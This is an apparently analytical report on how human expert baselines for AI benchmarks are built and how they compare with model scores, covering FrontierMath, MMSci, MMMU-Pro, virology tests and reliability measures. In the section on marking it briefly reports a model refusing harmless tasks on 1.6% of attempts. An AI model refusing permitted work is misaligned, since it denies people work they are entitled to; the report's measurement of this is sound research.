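A third explanation for the mismatch, errors in the problems themselves, emerged a year later. At the release, Epoch had estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems were erroneous, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five.

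The 2025 teams worked on the uncorrected problems. If the 23 problems were typical, about ten had some kind of error. Most of those were probably among the 15 that nobody solved, because sound reasoning is unlikely to produce a wrong twenty-digit answer. The published human scores and the model's 22% are therefore probably too low.

Epoch AI's *o4-mini* page now lists a score of 36% for the model, apparently on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. This almost exactly matches the reweighted estimate, so the full-benchmark score of 19% may have been misleading. The match could also be a coincidence, because the newer score may come from a higher reasoning setting and Epoch has since allowed models to write much more before they answer.

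### What more time would do

The model took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem. A team that tackled all 23 problems together would have had less than 12 minutes for each. If its members divided the problems among themselves, they had a combined 18 to 22.5 hours, or 47 to 59 minutes per problem. Participants who answered Epoch's survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

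These times are short for FrontierMath. Epoch says a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. With 16 research-level problems on the list, even a team with the right specialist must have had too little time to solve some of them.

Epoch argues that people would gain from more time, citing related work on machine-learning tasks in which AI performance levels off after a while and human performance keeps rising. That evidence applies only partly to FrontierMath, because an engineer can improve a machine-learning system a little every hour, while a FrontierMath answer is either right or wrong. The competition had a single time limit, so it can't show how fast scores would have risen. If extra time had let every team solve all the problems that any team solved, the average would have gone from 19% to 35%. To raise it further, someone would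 have had to solve one of the 15 problems that no team solved, some of which had no valid answer key.

Models can benefit from a higher limit on tokens too, the word fragments they read and write. GPT-5 scored 25% when Epoch limited it to 100,000 tokens and 29% when the limit was 1 million. It had exceeded the lower limit on only 3% of the problems, so some of the 4-point gain was probably chance.

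The teams also had internet access, while Epoch's standard set-up lets a model run Python code but not search the web. Web search can help with problems that depend on an obscure result. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system in Epoch's records had solved, which Epoch attributes to the agent's access to web search.

### The forecast for 2025 and the scores since

Epoch expected models to exceed its human range of 30% to 50% "unambiguously" by the end of 2025. The scores available at the time fell slightly short of that. In October the best single run scored 29%. On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and reported that the Thinking version had solved 40.3% of Tiers 1 to 3, a record according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025). The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists the previous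 model, GPT-5.1, at 31.0%.

Whether models outscored humans depends on which human score is used. GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% with single attempts, so it should be compared with the average team's 30%, which it beat by ten points. The 52% pools the results of all eight teams, so it should be compared with a pooled model score. GPT-5 reached only 43% in eight attempts. By October, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, but that took 127 runs.

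Faulty answer keys had also lowered the models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists the December model at 67% on the corrected problems, again apparently for Tiers 1 to 3. That score isn't directly comparable with the human 52%, which comes from uncorrected problems. If we generously assume that the unsolved Tier 2 problem and half of the Tier 3 problems were faulty, and leave them out, the pooled teams would score 20% + 40% + 2/8 × 40% = 70%, slightly more than GPT-5.2.

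Models passed that figure too within six months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who contributed to Tier 4 recalls the feeling at FrontierMath's launch that models would stay below 5% for years. But they reached 10% to 25% within months, so Epoch commissioned Tier 4, with problems suitable for a professional mathematician or a very gifted graduate student. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 private problems. Epoch now lists a best score of 100%. The 2025 competition included no Tier 4 problems, so its human scores don't show how people would do on that tier.

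In a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham argues that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four properties: being text-only, quick to do, easy to grade, or a test on which human experts beat the models. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark Epoch announced that September, Adamczewski and Bloom describe 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems, and the other four systems scored zero. The human score was also zero when Bloom chose the problems, because no human had solved any of them.

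## Who counts as an expert and how experts in different fields differ

The people called experts are mostly exam candidates for MMLU, college seniors for MMMU, and people who have or are working towards PhDs for GPQA. These groups would probably get quite different scores on the same questions. Some studies rely on people's own claims to be experts, which can be very weak evidence that they are.

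### Self-declared experts

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) investigated whether language models could replace the student assistants who label data for linguists. The task was to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, one specific person or no one in particular (as in "every driver should check their mirrors"). The 73 participants each read a 250-word explanation, worked through ten examples and classified 48 comments. Random guessing would be correct about 33% of the time.

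| Group | People | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers who listed "English language" as a skill | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other Prolific workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

The workers who claimed expertise did no better than those who didn't. Hartmann thinks linguistics probably helps with the task, but that Prolific's "English language" category didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. The only similar category was English literature, so someone who just had good English could honestly have ticked the box.

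The students did better even though English was their second language and all the Prolific workers were native speakers. Choosing people by their results may therefore work better than asking them what they are good at. But there were only seven students, and two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. Chance alone would also produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

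Hartmann also tried to pick out the good annotators afterwards, using each person's score on four comments that made sense only in the context of the surrounding discussion. Hartmann excluded anyone who scored below chance and kept the better half of the rest. This left 18 of the 41 self-declared experts and two of the seven students, who together averaged 78.5%, less than the students' average before any screening. Four comments are too few to judge anyone by, and the filter removed some good annotators. The five excluded students must have averaged at least 76%, well above the typical Prolific worker.

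A majority vote of the students and the self-declared experts scored 86.2%, and the best student scored 95.7%. The best language model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, which was 26 points higher than the average self-declared expert.

### When crowd workers were the human standard

In older language benchmarks, the "human performance" that models had to beat came mostly from crowd workers. Declerck and colleagues reviewed how the makers of SuperGLUE and SQuAD obtained it. In SQuAD, a reading test, the answer to each question is a short stretch of a Wikipedia article.

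The rules for taking part varied by task. For one SuperGLUE task, workers needed at least 50 earlier jobs on Mechanical Turk, a 95% acceptance rate and an address in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom. For another, they had to score at least 65% on 20 practice items. For a third, four native speakers answered all 166 test items, and their majority vote became the human score. None of these rules required any training in language, and a high acceptance rate mainly shows that a worker's earlier customers were satisfied.

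The scoring also differed between the two versions of SQuAD. For the first, the makers collected at least three answers per question, treated one as the human answer and scored it against the others. This probably underestimated human performance, because two careful readers can mark slightly different stretches of text. For the second, the makers took a majority vote of about five answers per question.

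The best systems beat the human score by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second, and they were ahead on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. Declerck and colleagues concluded that claims of superhuman performance were "not adequately grounded", but they also made clear that the evidence didn't show people to be better. They noted that in chess, IBM's Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov, while language researchers often estimated the human level "naively or vaguely". They recommended describing the participants and publishing each person's answers, so that others could recalculate the score under a different rule.

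### PhD holders in ten sciences

Newer benchmarks more often use people with degrees, although some still hire them through the same platforms. *MMSCI* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test built from figures in the journal *Nature Communications*. Test-takers match a figure with its caption, or one panel with the part of the caption that describes it. Guessing gets about 23% right.

Li and colleagues used Prolific to hire 30 people with verified PhDs, three in each of ten fields. Each was meant to answer 75 questions in their own field, with a suggested limit of one minute per question. The 69.5% listed for "PhD Experts" in the results table is the average of the best scorer in each field. Even if the three people in a field were equally able, the best of them would score about 4.5 points above their average by luck, so a typical participant probably scored 65% or less.

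The counts here are inferred from the published percentages, which show that the climate and Earth science experts had fewer than 75 questions. The last column shows how many of the journal's subject categories Li and colleagues merged into each field.

| Field | Best scorer's correct answers | Score | Subjects merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 69 of 75 | 92.0% | 1 |
| Materials science | 67 of 75 | 89.3% | 2 |
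| Climate science | 43 of 52 | 82.7% | 1 |
| Biomedical sciences | 57 of 75 | 76.0% | 8 |
| Biochemistry | 52 of 75 | 69.3% | 5 |
| Physics | 50 of 75 | 66.7% | 2 |
| Health and medicine | 47 of 75 | 62.7% | 15 |
| Environment | 46 of 75 | 61.3% | 4 |
| Earth sciences | 37 of 71 | 52.1% | 6 |
| Biological sciences | 32 of 75 | 42.7% | 11 |

The highest and lowest scores are 49 points apart. By Miller's formula, a score of 69% on 75 items has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the scores of ten equally able people taking equally hard tests would typically span about 16 points. A chi-square test, which compares the spread between groups with the spread expected by chance, gives 77, while chance alone would give about 9. The probability of getting a value this high by chance is less than one in a billion.

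This test accounts only for luck in which questions came up. It can't show whether chemists in general would beat biologists on such questions, because each score belongs to one person. Li and colleagues didn't publish the other 20 people's scores, so readers can't compare the differences between fields with those between people in the same field.

### Students in six disciplines

Yue and colleagues estimated human scores for the ten-option questions in MMMU-Pro from the MMMU students' old answers. These scores differ much less between fields.

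| Discipline | Questions | Lowest students | Middle students | Top students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 95 | 77.9% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| Science | 93 | 78.5% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| Art and design | 84 | 77.4% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Technology and engineering | 147 | 73.5% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| Humanities and social science | 66 | 63.6% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Health and medicine | 92 | 65.2% | 72.8% | 84.8% |
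| Gap between highest and lowest discipline | | 14.9 points | 15.6 points | 7.7 points |
| Probability of this much spread by chance | | 10% | 7% | 83% |

The differences between disciplines are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in any of the three columns, and for the top students there is no sign of a difference. But the test is somewhat too likely to miss a real difference, because ranking the students within each subject removes some of the random variation from each column.

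Averaging all three students' scores avoids this problem. The average ranges from 74% in the humanities and in health to 85% in business. If every answer were independent, chance would produce a spread this large only about 0.3% of the time. The true probability is higher, because students who answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong. The disciplines probably do differ by several points, but it is hard to say by how much.

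Scores in single subjects vary more. The top biology student got an estimated 13 of 20 questions right (65%), while the top physics student got all 24 right. But with only about 19 questions per subject, luck alone could spread 30 scores over about 30 percentage points, even if ability were equal.

The disciplines look more alike here than in MMSci in part because each score combines results from four to seven students in different subjects, so strong and weak results partly cancel out. The questions are also college-level, whereas MMSci's figures come from research articles.

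### Why fields differ

Some sets of questions are harder than others. In MMMU-Pro, the three biology students each have an estimated score of 13 out of 20, while the three physics students have 23, 23 and 24 out of 24. If the biology students had just been weaker, the best of them would probably have scored higher than the worst. More likely, all three missed the same few questions.

MMSci's biology questions may also be harder to answer within a minute. Captions in cell biology average 204 words, compared with 89 in chemistry, and longer captions usually mean more panels to check. The biologist's worst result, 32%, was on questions that give part of a caption and ask for the matching panel. But caption length can't be the whole explanation, because the biomedical expert scored 88% on the same type of question, and captions in neuroscience, one of the biomedical subjects, average 198 words.

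The clarity of the questions doesn't explain the gap either. Li and colleagues asked their experts to rate each question from 1 to 5 for how clear it was and how much scientific understanding it needed. The chemistry and biology questions both averaged 3.8, but the best chemist scored more than twice as high as the best biologist.

Specialisation probably matters more. "Biological sciences" in MMSci covers 11 of the journal's subjects, from zoology to bioinformatics, and someone with a PhD in plant science may never have used most of the methods in the other ten. Scores average 78% in the five fields that merge the fewest subjects and 61% in the other five. Counting subjects is a crude measure of breadth, because the journal treats chemistry, a very broad field, as a single subject. Ten fields are also too few for a firm conclusion.

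Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use "expert" more loosely still in *MMVU*, a benchmark of questions about specialist videos. Five people each answered 120 questions, 30 from each of four disciplines (science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences). Three were graduate students in biology, anaesthesiology and East Asian literature, and the other two had co-written the paper, so most of them were working outside their own field most of the time. They averaged 49.7% without help, scoring lowest in healthcare (42.7%). When they could consult textbooks and the internet, the average rose to 86.8%, which Zhao and colleagues use as the level of "human experts". That score measures the ability of educated people to answer questions on mostly unfamiliar subjects by looking things up. An engineer's score on the engineering questions could be quite different.

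Fields also differ in how settled their answers are. MMMU-Pro includes an engineering question about the minimum diameter of a copper bar under a given load, and everyone who calculates it correctly gets the same answer. Two historians could reasonably disagree on a history question about the main point of a political cartoon. Declerck and colleagues note that people can label the same sentence differently because of their backgrounds or vague instructions, even when everyone is careful.

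In the pronoun study, the instructions classed "they" as plural when it refers to "everyone" or "no one". Many participants chose "generic" instead, which follows another rule in the same instructions. Hartmann judged their choice reasonable and revised the categories for future work. Counting "generic" as correct on the three affected items would raise the screened group's average by about one point. The language models tended to follow the instructions as written, and those answers were marked correct.

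Wrong answer keys can also lower experts' scores, and they are more common in some fields than others, as MMLU's virology items show. Declerck and colleagues give an example from BoolQ, SuperGLUE's yes/no task. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and according to the passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The keyed answer is yes, so a careful reader who answers no is marked wrong. Such errors should be very rare in MMSci, because the key is the caption that the scientists wrote for their own figure. They are therefore unlikely to explain the biologist's score of 42.7%.

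The last cause is the availability of experts. Li and colleagues sorted the journal's subjects into 18 fields but tested people in only ten, because they couldn't find suitable PhD holders on Prolific for the rest. The eight untested fields include engineering, mathematics and computing, and astronomy. Even in the ten tested fields, the participants may have been only a loose match, because a verified degree in biology, for example, doesn't show whether someone still works in research, or on what.

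The best of the three biologists scored 42.7%, so hiring one weak biologist can't explain the low result. The other two scores would help to identify the cause. If they were also around 40%, the questions were probably hard for anyone with that degree. If they were close to the 23% expected from guessing, it is more likely that those two biologists were a poor match for the questions or weren't trying very hard.

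### Virologists at 22%

Experts can score far below 90% even in their own speciality. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, they developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 virologists. The newsletter issue *aisn 52 an expert virology benchmark* reports that virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. On questions matched to each virologist's own area, o3 outscored 94% of them.

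A score of 22.1% is lower than the 25% that guessing yields on ordinary four-option questions. It would be strange if trained virologists knew less than nothing, so the format is probably harsher than that. Some multiple-choice tests, for example, require the test-taker to select every correct option and give no credit for a partly correct answer. If someone judges each of five options correctly 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they get the whole question right only

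0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

of the time. A person who knows a good deal about the subject can therefore end up with a score in the low twenties.

This makes it misleading to compare the virologists' 22.1% with the 69.7% that OpenAI's recruited experts scored on GPQA Diamond, where one of four options is correct. The gap doesn't show that virologists know their subject less well than those experts know theirs. Comparing the virologists with o3 is much more informative, if both were scored by the same rule.

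Experts scored similarly low on a related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model called Beam, includes results on this test. SecureBio reports that a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists, even though they answered sets of questions tailored to their individual areas.

The virology test has also changed since 2025. It now has 279 questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and 172 of them need images. Beam answered only the 107 text-only questions. The virologists' 22.1% comes from the original 322-question test, so they might score higher or lower on the text-only set.

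### What an average over fields hides

The average expert score in MMSci, 69.5%, is close to the scores of the best biochemist (69.3%) and the best physicist (66.7%), but the other eight scores are all more than six points away from it. The average also depends on which fields Li and colleagues could recruit for. Under the same hiring rules, time limit and question type, it would have been 88% with only chemistry, materials science and climate science, which is close to the figures often quoted for human experts, and 52% with only biology, Earth science and environment.

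A model can therefore outscore the average expert while scoring below the experts in several fields. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.2% on MMSci, almost 11 points above the experts' average. Li and colleagues don't report its score by field, but a score of 80.2% in every field would have put it behind the best chemist, materials scientist and climate scientist, and 37 points ahead of the best biologist.

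MMMU-Pro has scores by discipline for both students and an old model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores are from the screenshot version of the benchmark, and the students' scores are the estimates described earlier.

| Discipline | Middle students | GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and engineering | 78.2% | 37.7% | 40.5 points |
| Science | 84.9% | 46.7% | 38.2 points |
| Business | 88.4% | 57.5% | 30.9 points |
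| Health and medicine | 72.8% | 49.7% | 23.1 points |
| Art and design | 83.3% | 63.1% | 20.2 points |
| Humanities and social science | 75.8% | 60.1% | 15.7 points |
| All questions | 80.8% | 49.7% | 31.1 points |

The overall gap of 31 points is close to the gap in business, but it is much larger than the gap in the humanities and smaller than the gap in engineering. The humanities were also among the harder disciplines for the students but among the easier ones for GPT-4o, and the reverse was true of science. A new version of the benchmark with more humanities questions and fewer in science and engineering would therefore make GPT-4o appear closer to the human level, even if the model had not improved.

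## What must match before human and model accuracy can be compared

A ten-point gap between a model and a human baseline may come from a difference in ability or from a difference in the tests they took. To rule out the second explanation, humans and models must get the same questions, the same time and the same marking scheme. None of the five benchmarks meets all three conditions. For GPQA, the table uses the scores of the experts OpenAI recruited, because the original validators helped choose the questions.

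| Benchmark | People | Items they answered | Tools | Time | Aggregation | Models on the same test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None (estimate for exam candidates at the 95th percentile) | None | – | – | Average over 57 subjects, some of them guesses | No |
| MMMU | 90 college seniors, three per subject | 900, 30 per person | Textbooks, no internet | Not published | Best, middle or worst of three in each subject | Same items, but no textbooks |
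| GPQA Diamond | PhD holders, number not published | 198 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Same items, other conditions unknown |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None | None | – | – | – | No |
| FrontierMath | About 40, in eight teams | 23 | Internet and code, no AI | 4.5 hours for all 23 | Average team, or solved by any team | Same items for two models, which worked without teammates |

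Only FrontierMath combines shared items with well-documented conditions, and its human test had just 23 problems.

### Unequal conditions

Differences in tools often favour people. MMMU's students had their textbooks and the FrontierMath teams had the web, while models usually worked without either.

Time is harder to match. The closest equivalent to a time limit for a model is a cap on how much reasoning it may write before answering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got 83.8% right at its high reasoning setting and 55.0% when it wrote no reasoning. If people scored 70% on these prompts, the model would beat them at the high setting and score below them without reasoning.

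Developers can also try many prompts and methods before reporting a score, whereas people usually take a test once, without practice. A change of method alone raised Gemini Ultra's MMLU score from 83.7% to 90.04%. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, asks developers to list their prompts, tools and sampling methods. Its invented example of a good report describes generating five responses per question and keeping the highest-scoring one. If answers are marked only right or wrong, this is equivalent to pass@5, which counts a question as correct when at least one of five responses is correct.

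Marking can differ too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a person marked the human answers and a language model marked the models' answers. When another model checked the answers marked wrong, it judged about 3% of them possibly correct, so the effect is probably small in this case. Kelly and colleagues also count a refusal as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, even though the tasks were harmless. Refusals could lower a model's score more on questions about viruses or toxins, which a human expert would answer.

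Contamination favours models. If a model has memorised the answers to 10% of the items and can work out 70% of the rest, it scores

10% + 0.9 × 70% = 73%

and moves ahead of an expert who scores 72%. People can have a similar advantage. Some MMMU questions come from textbooks, so a student may occasionally have had the source of a question on the desk.

A benchmark can also lose its value without a leak. Bean and colleagues point out that developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so their methods gradually become tailored to it. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items secret, and Kelly and colleagues have withheld 432 of their 544 prompts.

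Fatigue and weak incentives can lower human scores. A mathematician may become less accurate by the fifth hour of a competition, while a model doesn't become less accurate from having already answered a thousand questions. Testers can check for fatigue by giving each person the items in a different random order and comparing accuracy early and late in the session. Incentives matter most for mistakes that a second look would catch. One draft task for *Humanity's First Exam*, later removed, was to list the capital letters in a sentence, and three of four people left one out or added one. A bonus for correct answers might have persuaded them to check their work.

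### Comparing the same items

If a model and an expert have answered the same items, the most informative items are those that only one of them got right. Suppose the results on 200 items are:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The model scores 75% and the expert 55%. Let b be the number of items that only the model got right, c the number that only the expert got right, and n the number of all items. The difference in accuracy is

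(b − c) / n = (50 − 10) / 200 = 20 points

To find its standard error, give each item +1 if only the model was right, −1 if only the expert was, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is (b − c)/n and the average of their squares is (b + c)/n. Their variance is therefore (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = √( 60 − 8 ) / 200 ≈ 3.6 points

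The 95% range for the model's lead is about 13 to 27 points. A reader with only the two percentages would have to treat them as results from separate tests, which gives a standard error of 4.7 points. The paired standard error is smaller because both test-takers tend to get the easy items right and the hard ones wrong, and those items are no evidence of who is better.

On FrontierMath, the eight teams together solved three problems that o4-mini-medium missed, and the model solved none that they missed, so b is 0 and c is 3. The teams' pooled lead is 3/23, or 13 points. Pairing the scores reduces the standard error of that lead from 13.1 points to 7.0. But with only three disagreements, the formula is a rough guide. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either side, all three would favour the same side a quarter of the time.

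The calculation requires the expert's and the model's answers to every item, which is a good reason to publish individual answers as well as totals. If several experts answered each item, the share who got it right can replace the single expert's score of right or wrong. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the differences between the expert and model scores on each item, divided by the square root of the number of items.

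### Why more items cannot replace more experts

The error of 3.6 points covers only chance in which items were on the test, so it applies to a comparison between the model and that one expert. If the expert represents a whole profession, the error must also account for chance in which expert took the test.

Suppose experts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error for a comparison with the average expert is then

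√( 3.6² + 10² ) ≈ 10.6 points

and the 95% range for the model's 20-point lead runs from −1 to 41. The model clearly beat this expert, but it may not be better than the average one. Even with 20,000 items, the error would still be about 10 points.

The same holds for a group. If k experts each answer n items, and each gets a different random set, the standard error of their average score is

√( s²/k + (m(1 − m) − s²) / (kn) )

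where m is the average accuracy in the profession and s is the standard deviation between experts. More items shrink only the second term. With m at 70% and s at 10 points, the results are:

| Experts | Items each | Answers in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 6.8 points |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 6.1 points |
| 3 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 5.8 points |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 3.4 points |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 2.6 points |

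Thirty experts who answer 20 items each give a much better estimate of average expert accuracy than three who answer 5,000 each, even though they give 600 answers in total rather than 15,000. A tester who gives each expert 50 items would need 22 experts to estimate the average to within 5 points either way.

Assuming the same spread between people, chance differences in who took part add only about one point of error to the mean score of MMMU's 90 students, but almost six points to the mean for a single subject, which has only three students. No one can calculate this error for GPQA Diamond because OpenAI hasn't published how many experts it recruited.

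### Equal accuracy and unequal reliability

Two test-takers can have the same accuracy but differ in reliability. Suppose one always answers the same 90 of 100 questions correctly and fails the other ten, while another has an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. Both average 90%. If they attempt each question four times, the first gets 90 questions right on all four attempts, while the second gets about 66 (100 × 0.9⁴). Under pass@4, which requires only one success in four attempts, the second scores almost 100% and the first still scores 90%.

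Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model tries each prompt six times, and the paper uses those attempts to estimate pass^4, the chance that four attempts at a prompt all succeed. A model that is right five times out of six has an accuracy of 83% and a pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, of 100%. Its pass^4 is only 33%, because just 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts exclude the failure. The strictest measure multiplies the pass^4 of the four prompts in a family, so that all 16 attempts must succeed.

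| Model | Single attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

OpenAI's two models are half a point apart on a single attempt. Astra's three prompt-level scores are almost identical, so it nearly always fails the same few prompts. Sol's failures vary more between attempts, so it does better than Astra when one success is enough and worse when every attempt must succeed. The two models are 5.5 points apart on whole families, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

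Kelly and colleagues did test people, but did not measure their reliability. Four people answered each of 315 original prompts once, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and got 80.3% right. The human score on the 136 originals in the final benchmark was 90.8%, but a prompt was kept only if at least three of the four people had solved it. This rule raised the human score, as GPQA Diamond's selection rule did, and meant it could not be lower than 75%. New participants would probably score below 90.8%.

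The prompts were also chosen to be hard for models, since at least one of five models had to make a mistake on each original. Both rules favour people, but 12 of the 18 models in the main results scored above 90.8% on a single attempt. Most of those 18 were released after the prompts were finished, so the rule about model mistakes affected them less. People answered only the originals, but models found the variants about equally hard. On tasks chosen because people find them easy, the best models now make fewer mistakes than a person working unaided.

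The paper therefore can't show that models are less reliable than people, because nobody repeated a task or tried the variants. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance on every attempt, all 16 attempts would succeed only

0.908¹⁶ ≈ 21%

of the time, which would put them between the two weakest models. Real people would probably do better than this, because their mistakes are not independent, and someone who has solved a task once will often remember how. A fair test would have the same people come back on different days and answer reworded versions.

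The size of a mistake matters as well as how often it happens. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, compared OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 with entries to a 2016 competition for statisticians. Entrants had to write one script that would estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets, which they could not see. Nine teams of PhD-level statisticians had entered. Perrett and colleagues gave the model the same instructions and collected 20 independent scripts:

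| Outcome | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 |
| Ran, but with extreme errors | 5 |
| Ran, but did worse than most experts | 4 |
| Close to the middle of the human field | 8 |

Two of the scripts had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. For comparison, statisticians generally call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. In all five scripts that failed extremely, the model wrote a complicated weighting method from scratch and made a conceptual mistake. The eight good scripts used an existing software package for a different method.

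The experts were also better on average, but this example shows that you can't judge a single piece of work well from an average. Eight of the 20 scripts were good. If a statistician picked five at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was good and a 0.4% chance that all five were. So the model is fairly useful if the person using it can recognise a good script, and dangerous otherwise.

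Perrett and colleagues emphasise that the human results varied far less than the model's. The comparison is uneven because it uses 20 attempts by one model but only one entry from each of nine teams. A team could have discarded a bad draft before entering, and no team did the task twice. The model is also about a year old, and later ones may fail less often. Perrett and colleagues also state in their introduction that human experts answered 90% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but no one has measured that score.

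### People and models on one scale

Another way to deal with mismatched tests is to estimate a general level of ability from whichever tests each group happened to take. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this for models. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and expects the model's score to follow an S-shaped curve:

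score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope a shows how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. At a slope of 1, a model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%, and a model one point more capable scores 73%. The method fits C, D and a to all known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

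General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people to the calculation as if they were models. The human scores come from the published literature:

| Group | Capability | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
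| Domain Expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

A Skilled Generalist is someone with an advanced education in another field. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is also at 2.54, and OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, is at 2.81. The lab estimates from the trend in the leading models that AI overtook domain experts in May 2025 and will overtake top performers around October 2027.

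Any problem with the underlying scores also affects these positions. The Domain Expert level depends on 89.8% for MMLU, which is an estimate and not a score that experts achieved, and on 81.2% for GPQA, which came from validators who helped to choose the questions. The MMLU estimate arguably belongs in the Top Performer group, because the lab's definition of that group includes people in the top 5% of test-takers. One of the committee's two scores, the 79.6% for PRBench Finance, is a rate of agreement between experts, not a share of correct answers.

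The Top Performer level looks weakest. It depends on one top player of GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photo was taken, and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes that the medallist's 90% covers all levels of the MATH benchmark, but the score treats it as a result on level 5, the hardest. This makes top performers seem more capable than the evidence supports. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had already scored 97.9% on MATH in early 2025, so a forecast that AI will pass this group in 2027 gives little information about mathematics.

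To get these results, the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. It considered them easy for people but, at least at first, hard for AI. With all 38 included, the Average Human ranked above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert.

This happened because the scale measures difficulty by how badly models do, and because the groups had taken different tests. An invented example uses the formula with a slope of 1. Models do badly on a common-sense test, so it gets a difficulty of 3, while a science exam gets 2. Average people score 84% on the common-sense test, and experts score 70% on the science exam:

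average people: 3 + ln(84/16) ≈ 4.7

experts: 2 + ln(70/30) ≈ 2.8

The average person seems far more capable, although neither group took the other's test. The experts would almost certainly have done well on the common-sense test too, but the calculation can't account for that.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tested this explanation by filling in some of the missing scores. Wherever average people had scored above 90% on a benchmark, it assumed that skilled generalists and experts would score 100%. Most expert groups then moved back above the Average Human. The Average Human still ranked too high, probably because the data include no scores for average people on the hardest benchmarks.

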